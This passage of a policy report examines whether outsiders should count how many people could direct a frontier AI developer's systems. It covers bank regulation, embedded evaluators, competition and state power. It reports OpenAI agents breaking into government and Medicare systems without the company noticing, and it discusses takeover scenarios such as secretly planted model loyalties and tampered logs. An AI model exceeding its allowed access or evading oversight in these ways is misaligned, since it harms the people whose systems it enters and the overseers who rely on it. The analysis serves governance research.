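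The United States tried a confidential register. From January 2024 the Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report anyone who owned at least 25 percent of them or had "substantial control", which included senior officers such as the chief executive and the general counsel even if they owned nothing. The reports went to a Treasury bureau called FinCEN, and only law enforcement, certain other agencies, and banks with the customer's consent could use them. But the law was aimed at shell companies. It exempted listed companies and most firms with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in US sales, so the large AI developers wouldn't have had to report.

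Small-business groups argued that the law was costly and intrusive, and that it reached into matters that belonged to the states. Judges in Alabama and Texas ruled against it. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against domestic companies and then exempted them from reporting altogether. They made up well over 99 percent of the roughly 32 million companies covered. Foreign companies registered in the US still have to report, but they don't have to name their American owners. An appeals court upheld the law that December, so domestic companies are exempt because of the Treasury's decision rather than a court ruling.

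FinCEN had estimated the first-year cost at more than $20 billion, or roughly $700 per company. The total was large because the law covered tens of millions of businesses, most of them harmless. If a duty on ten frontier developers cost each of them a thousand times as much, the total would be only $7 million.

### Approving managers and owners

Banking regulators go further, because they can turn people down. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which also dates from 2016, a bank needs approval before appointing someone to a top job such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who manages what. The public can look up the names, while the statements and maps go to the regulators. Parliament wanted this after the financial crisis, when it had been hard to hold any individual executive responsible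 for a bank's failures.

Regulators have punished few people under the regime. The best-known case, from 2018, bears directly on the fear of a map. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had hired. Barclays' security team got help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the writer. The regulators fined Staley £642,430, and he kept his job. The regime punished him only after the search, and the writer was protected mainly because nobody had the name.

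Bankers won an important change before the regime started. The original law would have held senior managers responsible for breaches in their area unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this, so the regulator now has to prove that a manager failed to take those steps. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed further changes, meant to halve the burden on firms. These would reduce the number of roles that need approval in advance, shorten the deadline for each decision from three months to two, and remove from legislation the yearly checks that firms make on a wider group of staff. The proposals keep the central idea that a named person answers for each important area.

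Bank owners need approval too. In Britain, anyone about to acquire 10 percent of a bank, or a smaller stake that brings significant influence, has to apply first. American regulators treat 25 percent of the votes as control and often presume it at 10 percent. Both countries add together the stakes of people who act in concert, and a count of the smallest sufficient group would have to do the same. Investors long complained that the Federal Reserve's wider test of "controlling influence" was unpredictable, and in 2020 the Fed published a list of the combinations of shares and business ties that would trigger a presumption of control.

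Even advance approval depends on honest answers. In 1981 the Federal Reserve allowed a group of Middle Eastern investors to buy a Washington banking company after they promised that BCCI, an international bank, would have no control over it. Some of the investors were fronts for BCCI, and the authorities took about a decade to establish this.

### What an AI count would have to ask

These laws identify owners and senior managers. A person-count threshold would have to identify who can do particular things to an AI system:

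- use versions of a model without the usual restrictions
- move a large block of computing power to another project
- change how the next model is trained
- switch off or edit the logs that record the other three.

For each task, the company would report how many people have permission to do it and how many would have to act together. The logs are especially important, because anyone who can secretly alter them can make the other numbers meaningless. Forethought already recommends that developers share information about how they use their computing power, which would help an outsider notice a private project.

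Most of the counting can be done from access records, without reading anyone's messages. But those records don't show who would refuse an improper order. Finding that out might require confidential interviews or looking into why colleagues left, which is closer to prying.

There are four broad ways to collect the information, and each one is more intrusive than the one before:

| Method | What outsiders see | What it can miss |
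|---|---|---|
| Published voting control | Who wins shareholder votes, which listed companies mostly publish anyway | Almost everything about who can use the systems |
| Confidential report of roles and numbers, without names | How many people can do each task, and in what kind of job | False or careless reports |
| Audited access records | Whether the reported numbers match the company's systems | Secret back doors, and staff who would refuse in practice |
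| Evaluators inside the company | How people really work and who gets overruled | Whatever the company keeps from the evaluators |

A report without names can still identify people by their job titles. If it lists the "head of training infrastructure" as one of two people who can retrain a model, anyone with a professional networking account can look her up. A safer report would give only the task and a range, such as 12 people with permission to copy the weights, of whom two to four would have to cooperate. The auditor could check the names on the company's premises and take away only the numbers. With the company's agreement, the auditor could also ask one of the 12 to try copying a dummy file alone.

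Some developers have already disclosed comparable secrets to an outsider. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot examined the risk from AI agents, not from executives, but it shows that four competitors can trust the same assessor.

### The promise of employee-like access

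In September 2026 the heads of two developers volunteered for the most intrusive option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own employees. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the same approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

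The two companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, according to unnamed sources. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, cited those sources. The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

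Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly.

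Other evaluators got less; SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs approval to publish. Anthropic also chose Accenture as an evaluator, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that a group of evaluators had opposed this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

METR's first large report after that showed the value and limits of deep access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he defended the redactions by saying the details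 were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that the project had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more encouraging for a person-count threshold. METR, an outsider, read a confidential report and agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it also published its doubts about the company's judgement, saying those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An auditor would have to examine and question a company's headcount in the same way.

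OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that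 assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that an investigation isn't independent when the company being investigated has so much say over it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticised are mostly in the assessors' own announcements. One term is particularly relevant to counting people. Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If an engineer said privately that the chief executive could bypass the approval system, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before publishing it. Apollo can, however, say publicly that OpenAI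 declined to confirm something.

Talking to evaluators may also be risky for staff. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a Formosa Deportiva article that seems to be copied from CNBC, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. But fear of such consequences can affect whether employees talk to evaluators, even if it is unjustified.

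By the end of November the promise had been only partly kept. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz blamed intellectual property and expense, and thought both would be obstacles even for well-meaning companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a new law with embedded evaluators as one of its five elements. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the duty would cover every frontier company and again follow the model of bank supervision.

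None of the assessments announced so far is meant to count the people who can direct a model. Those at OpenAI examine whether models deceive or work against their developers, and whether monitoring would catch them. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself. Evaluators who already study those controls wouldn't need much more access to count the people who can direct the model.

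### Would audited reporting be acceptable?

The best compromise seems to be the third method in the table, in which the employer reports numbers by task and an auditor checks the access records. It protects privacy well because the auditor looks at work permissions, which the employer already holds, and no personal details need to leave the building. Interviews intrude more, so they should be voluntary and confidential, and the auditor should use them only to find out whether people feel able to refuse.

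Trade secrets are a harder problem. Counting approvals doesn't reveal how a model works, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can work without seeing the models' design. But the count itself could be valuable to rivals. If a developer reported that the group needed for a training run had fallen from 300 people to 20, rivals would learn how far it had automated its research, which is close to what Anthropic redacted. Security details are also sensitive, because a hacker would benefit from knowing that one stolen account is enough. The exact numbers should therefore stay confidential, and the public could learn only whether a company had crossed the threshold. Even that would reveal something, and a company just above the threshold would have a reason to complain.

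The cost looks manageable for companies of this size. Six evaluators are about one for every 900 of Anthropic's employees. Reporting access after the fact also avoids the delay of having the state approve each person first, as it does with senior bankers. That delay would be a bigger problem here because engineers change projects far more often than banks change chief executives. The auditors' time may be scarcer than the companies' money. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Access records are easier to search than agents' conversations, but someone still has to understand the exceptions.

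Audited reporting reduces the risk that a count will help someone take over a developer, but doesn't remove it. A government that knew only the numbers would still know which developer was easiest to take over, because a company that two people can run has only two people to capture. Defenders can reply that a determined government could find this out through subpoenas or spies, and that the chief executive already knows which people the company depends on. If nobody outside the company may look, only the person best placed to misuse that knowledge can study it. This is a good argument for some outside count, but not for giving the results to a single official.

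Who receives the numbers matters as much as what the company reports. An auditor could send the same numbers to a regulator and to a legislative committee that includes the opposition, so that neither could use them without the other knowing. The company would keep the names, and officials would need a court order to get them. The employees concerned would be notified unless a judge agreed to delay the notice. A government willing to ignore its courts could still send the police for the list, but it would have to do so openly, and the people on the list might have time to call a lawyer.

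## Does competition already restrain the people at the top?

If rivals, customers and investors already restrained a developer's leaders, nobody would need to audit its access records. A chief executive who misuses a powerful system should lose customers to competitors, engineers to other employers, and the investors who pay for the next model. If she uses the system against anyone else, other companies have similar systems they can use to resist.

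This objection draws on debates about monopoly and about how widely AI is spread. The people who made those arguments weren't discussing headcounts; this report applies the arguments to a person-count threshold.

### Why rivals keep catching up

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that AI isn't one, because the fixed cost of training a frontier model is too small compared with the market. Training is still very expensive, while answering a question costs very little, which is why AI looks like a natural monopoly. But they put GPT-4's training at about $100 million and its successor's at perhaps $1 billion, when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025.

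Imitation is also much cheaper than leading. By an estimate they cite, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. If the first such model cost *C*<sub>0</sub>, matching it *t* months later costs

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

A rival could match a $1 billion model for $125 million two years later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024, although it far outperformed GPT-4. (That figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible.)

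Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base will keep the leading developer ahead, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, and user data adds little to that. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had plenty of money and computing power, yet two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook it.

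Competition also helps employees refuse improper orders. Goldstein and Salib mention rumours that Meta offered $100 million pay packages to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic. People with offers like that can risk losing their jobs by refusing, and OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 partly because Microsoft had jobs for them. This part of the objection bears most directly on a headcount. Competition doesn't change how many employees a leader needs, but it makes those employees more likely to refuse.

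### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single capabilities index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the top spot, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times and treated this as a sign of much fiercer competition.

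But a company can overtake its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini. Epoch's data show only eight changes of leading company in that period, all among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024, for 216 days from April 2025, and for about 200 days up to the end of June 2026. Other companies led for only about six weeks in those 21 months. Some margins were tiny, however. In June 2026 Anthropic's best model was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's, well within the margin of error, so rivals were usually closer than the list of leaders suggests.

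The lead has kept changing since then. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first overall, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October Astra shared the top spot with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and in November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading company from GPT-4 to that record. Small differences between editions mean little, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests, and Fable 5.1 went from 164 to 166 between September and October.

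Customers also have real alternatives. In November the three big US developers all released new flagship models within ten days, and Anthropic cut the input price of its top model from $10 to $8 per million tokens (pieces of text), according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google's best model led Anthropic's by 19 points that month on Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. Under the usual rating formula, a 19-point lead means users would prefer Google's answer about 53 percent of the time.

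Open models add another kind of rival, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag depends on what is being compared, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for spatial reasoning and hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives a range of lags from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

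| Comparison | Lag of open models behind closed ones |
|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| General capability, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| Hacking, 2026 (AISI, reported by The Decoder) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

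Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has already used an open model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, to help defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the article called this overstated, because attackers can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

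Competitors with similar models can also have very different amounts of computing power. Five companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A defender with an excellent open model but a thousandth of the attacker's chips can run far fewer copies than the attacker.

### Who decides what the systems do?

The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates three kinds of concentration that are often confused. Development is concentrated if a few organisations build the best models. Services are concentrated if a few companies host the models and sell access. Control is concentrated if a few people decide which tasks the systems perform. The post finds that development is concentrated and services are becoming more concentrated, but control is still spread among many users.

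Its author was mainly worried about AI systems uniting behind a goal of their own, but the distinction is useful here because a person-count threshold is about control. Goldstein and Salib cite a figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, each of whom tells a copy of the model what to do. If giving those instructions counts as control, then control of ChatGPT is spread across hundreds of millions of people.

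But users control their own tasks within limits the developer sets. They can't retrain the underlying model, lift its restrictions for themselves or move a data centre's chips to a private project. A small group inside the company may be able to do all of this, however many customers it has.

A commenter on the post made the related objection that whoever dominates development or services can cut everyone else off, and expected this to happen once AI began to advance very quickly. The author replied by comparing such a company to Amazon, which rents out servers and could in principle take them back. In practice, Amazon lets customers run what they like because it depends on their money and couldn't use all those servers itself. Contracts and laws might protect AI users as they protect people with bank accounts.

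The comparison works as long as the developer earns more by renting out its chips than by using them itself. Amazon has no use for millions of extra servers, but an AI developer might. If AI systems can do research, the developer could take chips back from customers and use them to run more AI researchers. It might eventually value that research more than the lost sales, and its customers would then lose their protection.

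Developers are still some way from that point because they need the revenue, but they already decide who gets which version. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has verified and to some business customers through a security product, as TecAdmin reported. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Both decisions have good safety reasons, but they also show that a customer's control over a powerful system can depend on the developer's permission.

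The post's author conceded that people might think control is decentralised when it isn't. He regarded this as a factual mistake, not a flaw in his three categories. That is a fair defence of the categories, but a warning system is meant to catch that mistake before someone exploits it.

### What customers and investors can punish

Customers can punish a company only for what they know about. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models without releasing them, and customers can't boycott a model that isn't for sale. If a chief executive had an internal model plant a hidden loyalty in its successor, the successor might still answer customers' questions as well as ever, giving them no sign that anything was wrong.

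When customers do learn of something, they switch only gradually. Use of Claude rose by over 40 percent in the spring of 2026 amid increased attention, according to Epoch AI, but it remained far behind ChatGPT. Goldstein and Salib argue that differences between products make monopoly less likely, since some people prefer Claude's personality and others ChatGPT's. These differences also make it harder for customers to leave in protest. A firm that has built its software around the best coding model would be significantly worse off if it switched to the second best.

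Investors have more leverage while developers need new money. Goldstein and Salib note that the leading companies spend all their profits on research and development, plus hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. A scandal that frightened off lenders and shareholders could delay the next model. But a developer that has just raised enough money for two years can wait for the scandal to pass. Where founders hold most of the votes, as at Meta and Alphabet, other shareholders who object can usually do little except sell. Investors also want profits, so they may not object to an abuse that makes the company richer.

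Rivals are probably the best of the three checks. They can build defences, expose a competitor's conduct and hire its unhappy staff. This limits what one company's leader can do to everyone else, but it doesn't add anyone to the group that can direct the company's own systems.

Competition might even shrink the group. A company under pressure to cut prices has a good reason to replace expensive staff with AI, and one that keeps its engineers as a safeguard may fall behind one that doesn't. Goldstein and Salib imagine a 2045 in which four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the world economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year and keeps about 1 percent as profit. They call such companies "immensely powerful" even though competition has removed their power to overcharge. They don't discuss how many people would run each company, but three people in charge of one could direct an enormous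 AI workforce without earning an unusual profit.

Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing about market power for now, but they favour more public governance of AI companies' decisions. Someone could accept all of their argument about monopoly and still want a danger threshold that counts people.

### When four months is a long time

A rival four months behind is close at today's pace. That gap could matter much more if AI speeds up AI research, a feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe.

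Suppose AI makes the leader's research three times as fast. The rival, still working at the old pace, needs four months to reach the point where the leader sped up. During those months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year:

$$4 \text{ months} \times 3 = 12 \text{ months of progress at the old pace}$$

If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, it still trails by four months, but the gap in capability has tripled, which an estimate of the lag in months would not reflect.

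AISI has a related worry about hacking. It says defenders can use the best closed systems to prepare for attacks before open models catch up. The developers of those systems have the same head start, and if one of them attacked, defenders might have to rely on models from several months earlier.

A short lead might not become a lasting one. 80,000 Hours concedes that the feedback might be weak or fade, giving slower companies time to catch up. Rivals can also copy published methods and hire people who know the unpublished ones. But copying gets harder if the leader doesn't release its best model, because competitors can't study its answers or train their own models on them.

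### What evidence would decide it?

The most useful missing figure is the gap between each developer's best internal model and the best one that outsiders can use. Epoch's index mostly can't show this gap, because unreleased systems often have no score. For example, its data include Google DeepMind's unreleased "AI co-mathematician" but no score for it. The delay before release also adds to the lag of open models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models trail released ones by four months, people who rely on open models are seven months behind the company's staff.

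The market objection would be strong if internal models were only a few weeks ahead and several rivals could match them soon afterwards, because a leader who misused her system would face opponents with nearly the same tools. A gap of a year would greatly weaken the objection, especially if the gap were growing. METR has already tested internal models at four developers, so outsiders could measure the gap if the companies agreed.

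An auditor could also track the share of a developer's chips used for internal work. A rise from a third to two-thirds would show that the developer needed its customers less. The auditor could then compare that share with the number of people who decide how to use the chips. If the share rose while the number of people fell, customers and staff would both be losing influence, even if the company's models and a rival's were still swapping first place every seven weeks.

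## Do governments already restrain the people at the top?

A government can restrain a chief executive in ways that a rival competing for her customers can't. It can arrest her, freeze her company's accounts, cut the power to its data centres or send soldiers to its offices. Even if three people could direct the best AI in the world, they would still live in a country with courts, police and an army, so a person-count threshold might only flag people the state could stop anyway.

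Governments have defeated powerful company leaders before. In 2003 Russian agents arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who ran the oil company Yukos and funded opposition parties. He spent ten years in prison, and most of Yukos ended up with a state-owned rival. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from more than half to about 6 percent. Wealth and voting control gave these men little protection, but few people could restrain the governments that defeated them.

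### Where the 23 percent comes from

The best recent statement of the objection comes from nonplus, who takes the danger seriously. In a November 2026 forecast, nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company make up about 8 points of that. The figure is low mainly because such a leader would first have to overcome their own government, whose officials could notice the threat and act against it.

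Most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company.

The forecast is conditional on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arriving this century and on AI systems obeying the people who control them, so anyone who doubts either condition has to scale the 23 percent down. For a reader who thinks there is an even chance that both hold, the forecast contributes

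$$0.5 \times 23\% = 11.5\%$$

to the overall chance of such an outcome, and the company-only routes contribute 4 percent. If AI systems don't do what anyone intends, the danger may be that nobody controls them, and no count of people would reveal that.

The numbers combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can expose contradictions between guesses, but it doesn't add evidence, and there is no record of past superintelligent companies to check the guesses against. The post warns that the ranges are wide.

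The company figure is also very sensitive to one judgement. Suppose (the split is invented) that it came from a 16 percent chance that a company leader gets into a position to seize power, and a 50 percent chance that the government then fails to stop her:

$$0.16 \times 0.50 = 8\% \qquad\qquad 0.16 \times 0.75 = 12\%$$

Someone who expected the government to fail three times in four would get 12 percent, without thinking any worse of company leaders. So the estimate depends heavily on how well governments can see what companies are doing and how quickly they can act.

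### What governments did in 2026

Governments did more about AI developers in 2026 than in earlier years, but little of it touched the people in charge.

Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers constrain the company much more than the person who runs it, because the company pays the fine and the rules don't address how many people could retrain the model.

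In the United States, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation can force a company to answer questions, but it doesn't yet stop anyone from doing anything. The FTC went further in its 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook, now Meta, which made Mark Zuckerberg personally certify that the company was complying. The settlement also created a privacy committee of independent directors whom he couldn't dismiss alone. The government thus deliberately added people to check one executive, at least on privacy. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it did too little to hold Zuckerberg responsible.

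The White House accord of 29 September does not constrain companies or people. According to Görgen's critical account, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), under the accord companies should put internal controls on training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Zuckerberg says that committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores the accord. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who sits on the board, so an auditor who found that he alone could direct the company's AI would be reporting to people he could replace. Trump also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but did not name its members or give it any powers.

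Anthropic was trying to restrain a government in its dispute with the Department of War over limits on the use of Anthropic's models. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls the dispute a "warning shot" for how the risks of concentrated power will materialise. A count of the company's executives would be the same whichever side won such a dispute, but a win for the government would constrain the company and free the government's own officials, while a win for the company would let its executives decide what an elected government may do with AI.

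### Would officials notice in time?

The forecast's low figure for company leaders depends on the government noticing if a company becomes too powerful. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that it would. In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, which regulates the country's financial markets. Researchers at Transluce discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. In June, another of its agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to Görgen.

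No executive seems to have planned these intrusions, and a government that suspected a coup would look much harder and could use subpoenas, informants and spies. But a government that learns months late about an intruder in its own health system shouldn't count on being told promptly about a secret training run.

A delay of a few months could be enough for a government to lose its power to restrain an AI company. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company slightly ahead of its competitors could soon have systems that neither they nor ordinary institutions could resist. The police and the army would then need that company's AI to protect them from everyone else's AI, and from the company's own. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, she would control the state's defences. Or the company could refuse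 to sell its best systems and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. In the first case, the government would use the AI every day without knowing whom it obeyed, and in the second, it might not know what the AI could do.

Cotra says both scenarios depend on how fast the research accelerates. With slower progress, officials would have more time to notice, and rivals would be closer behind. Her argument is about companies, but one of her remedies is close to a headcount rule. She wants internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something other than obey the law. She also wants companies to sell any model they use internally, so the government would at least know that the model exists. An outside party would have to verify that companies were doing both.

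The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is also worried about timing. In remarks quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he doubted that governance was mature enough to notice "when things are starting to go off the rails" and respond. He was talking about humans losing control of AI systems, not executives seizing power. But both would probably begin inside an AI developer, where officials would have the same trouble seeing them.

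People at the top may also make it harder to see what is happening. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar's main doubt about checks and balances was that society might lose its ability to understand events. Change could be too fast, or powerful people could deliberately spread confusion. She expects them to rely less on building robot armies than on turning public opinion against opponents and making deals with other powerful groups. Much of that conduct would be hard to prosecute as a crime.

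Even when a government notices a threat in time, very few people control its fastest ways to respond. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A president can sign an order in an afternoon. In April 1952 Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the government took them over that night. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal 55 days later, and Truman gave the mills back. If a president seized an AI developer because its chief executive seemed about to launch a coup, he might control the best AI in the world for just as long before the court ruled against him, and he might then disobey the ruling.

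### When the danger comes from the government

An army that could stop a company's chief executive could also help a president stay in office illegally. Often it doesn't, because soldiers and officials are slow to carry out their orders. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got inside anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end it, and Yoon gave in about six hours after his declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it attributed the quick end of martial law partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

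AI could remove this protection. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a forum post, argues that democracies prevent coups through shared ideas of legitimacy, professional norms and the many points at which someone can block a decision. All of these work only if whoever wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate. Dean suggests that the state could also raise its revenue from the output of data centres instead of human labour, which would leave taxpayers with less to bargain with.

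In Hadshar's scenario, a head of state with personally loyal AI systems later cancels an election. AI systems have replaced many of the officials and court staff who might have objected, and nobody has given those systems a good way to blow the whistle.

Some people expect the state to win a struggle with the companies. A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the government. The executive branch would then have great influence over which models companies release and what values they train into them. Amodei told CBS in September that one government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could", as quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He preferred some form of joint governance by several elected governments, which he said would take years. Amodei has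 an interest in keeping Anthropic from coming under a single government's control, but the forecast by nonplus also treats heads of government as the larger part of the problem.

Governments and AI companies may not fight at all. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, argue that public authority increasingly works through systems that technology companies build, so the companies aren't replacing the state. One of their examples is Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. If a president and an AI company worked together, the company would no longer have to get past the government, and the president would depend on fewer officials who might refuse orders.

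### Counting officials together with executives

Once the state is involved, a count limited to a company's staff can be wrong in both directions. Take three invented developers and the task of retraining a model that the military uses:

| Situation | Smallest sufficient group, counting only company staff | Smallest sufficient group, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Three executives can retrain the model, and no official has to agree | 3 | 3 |
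| Three executives can retrain it, but three of five commissioners must approve | 3 | 6 |
| Nine managers must approve and three engineers do the work, but an emergency law lets the president bypass the managers | 12 | 5 |

The commissioners at the second developer really do restrain the executives, and a company-only count would exaggerate the danger. The third developer has excellent internal checks, and it would be on the safe side of a threshold of ten. But the president, one official who delivers the order and the three engineers can do the job without the managers:

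$$k = \min(12,\ 1 + 1 + 3) = 5$$

Police and soldiers don't appear in the table because nobody needs their permission to retrain a model. They matter later, if someone uses the model to try to take over the country. The best answer to the objection that the state can always step in is that a person-count threshold should trigger a warning at the retraining stage, while the state can still respond. An army that could stop three executives makes the warning more useful, because someone could act on it.

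Counting officials is harder than counting executives. If a threshold counted only the people with formal authority over a decision, many countries would cross it immediately. For example, an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's approval, although military officers still have to carry out the order. It is therefore more useful to count the people an official needs when AI does the work, but much of the evidence for that count would be secret.

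The people doing the counting would also need protection from the person they were counting. Inspectors general, who investigate US government departments from the inside, are an obvious choice, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but declined to reinstate them. If the counters also reported to the legislature or the courts, the count would be harder to stop, and this would reduce the risk of giving one official a guide to capturing a developer.

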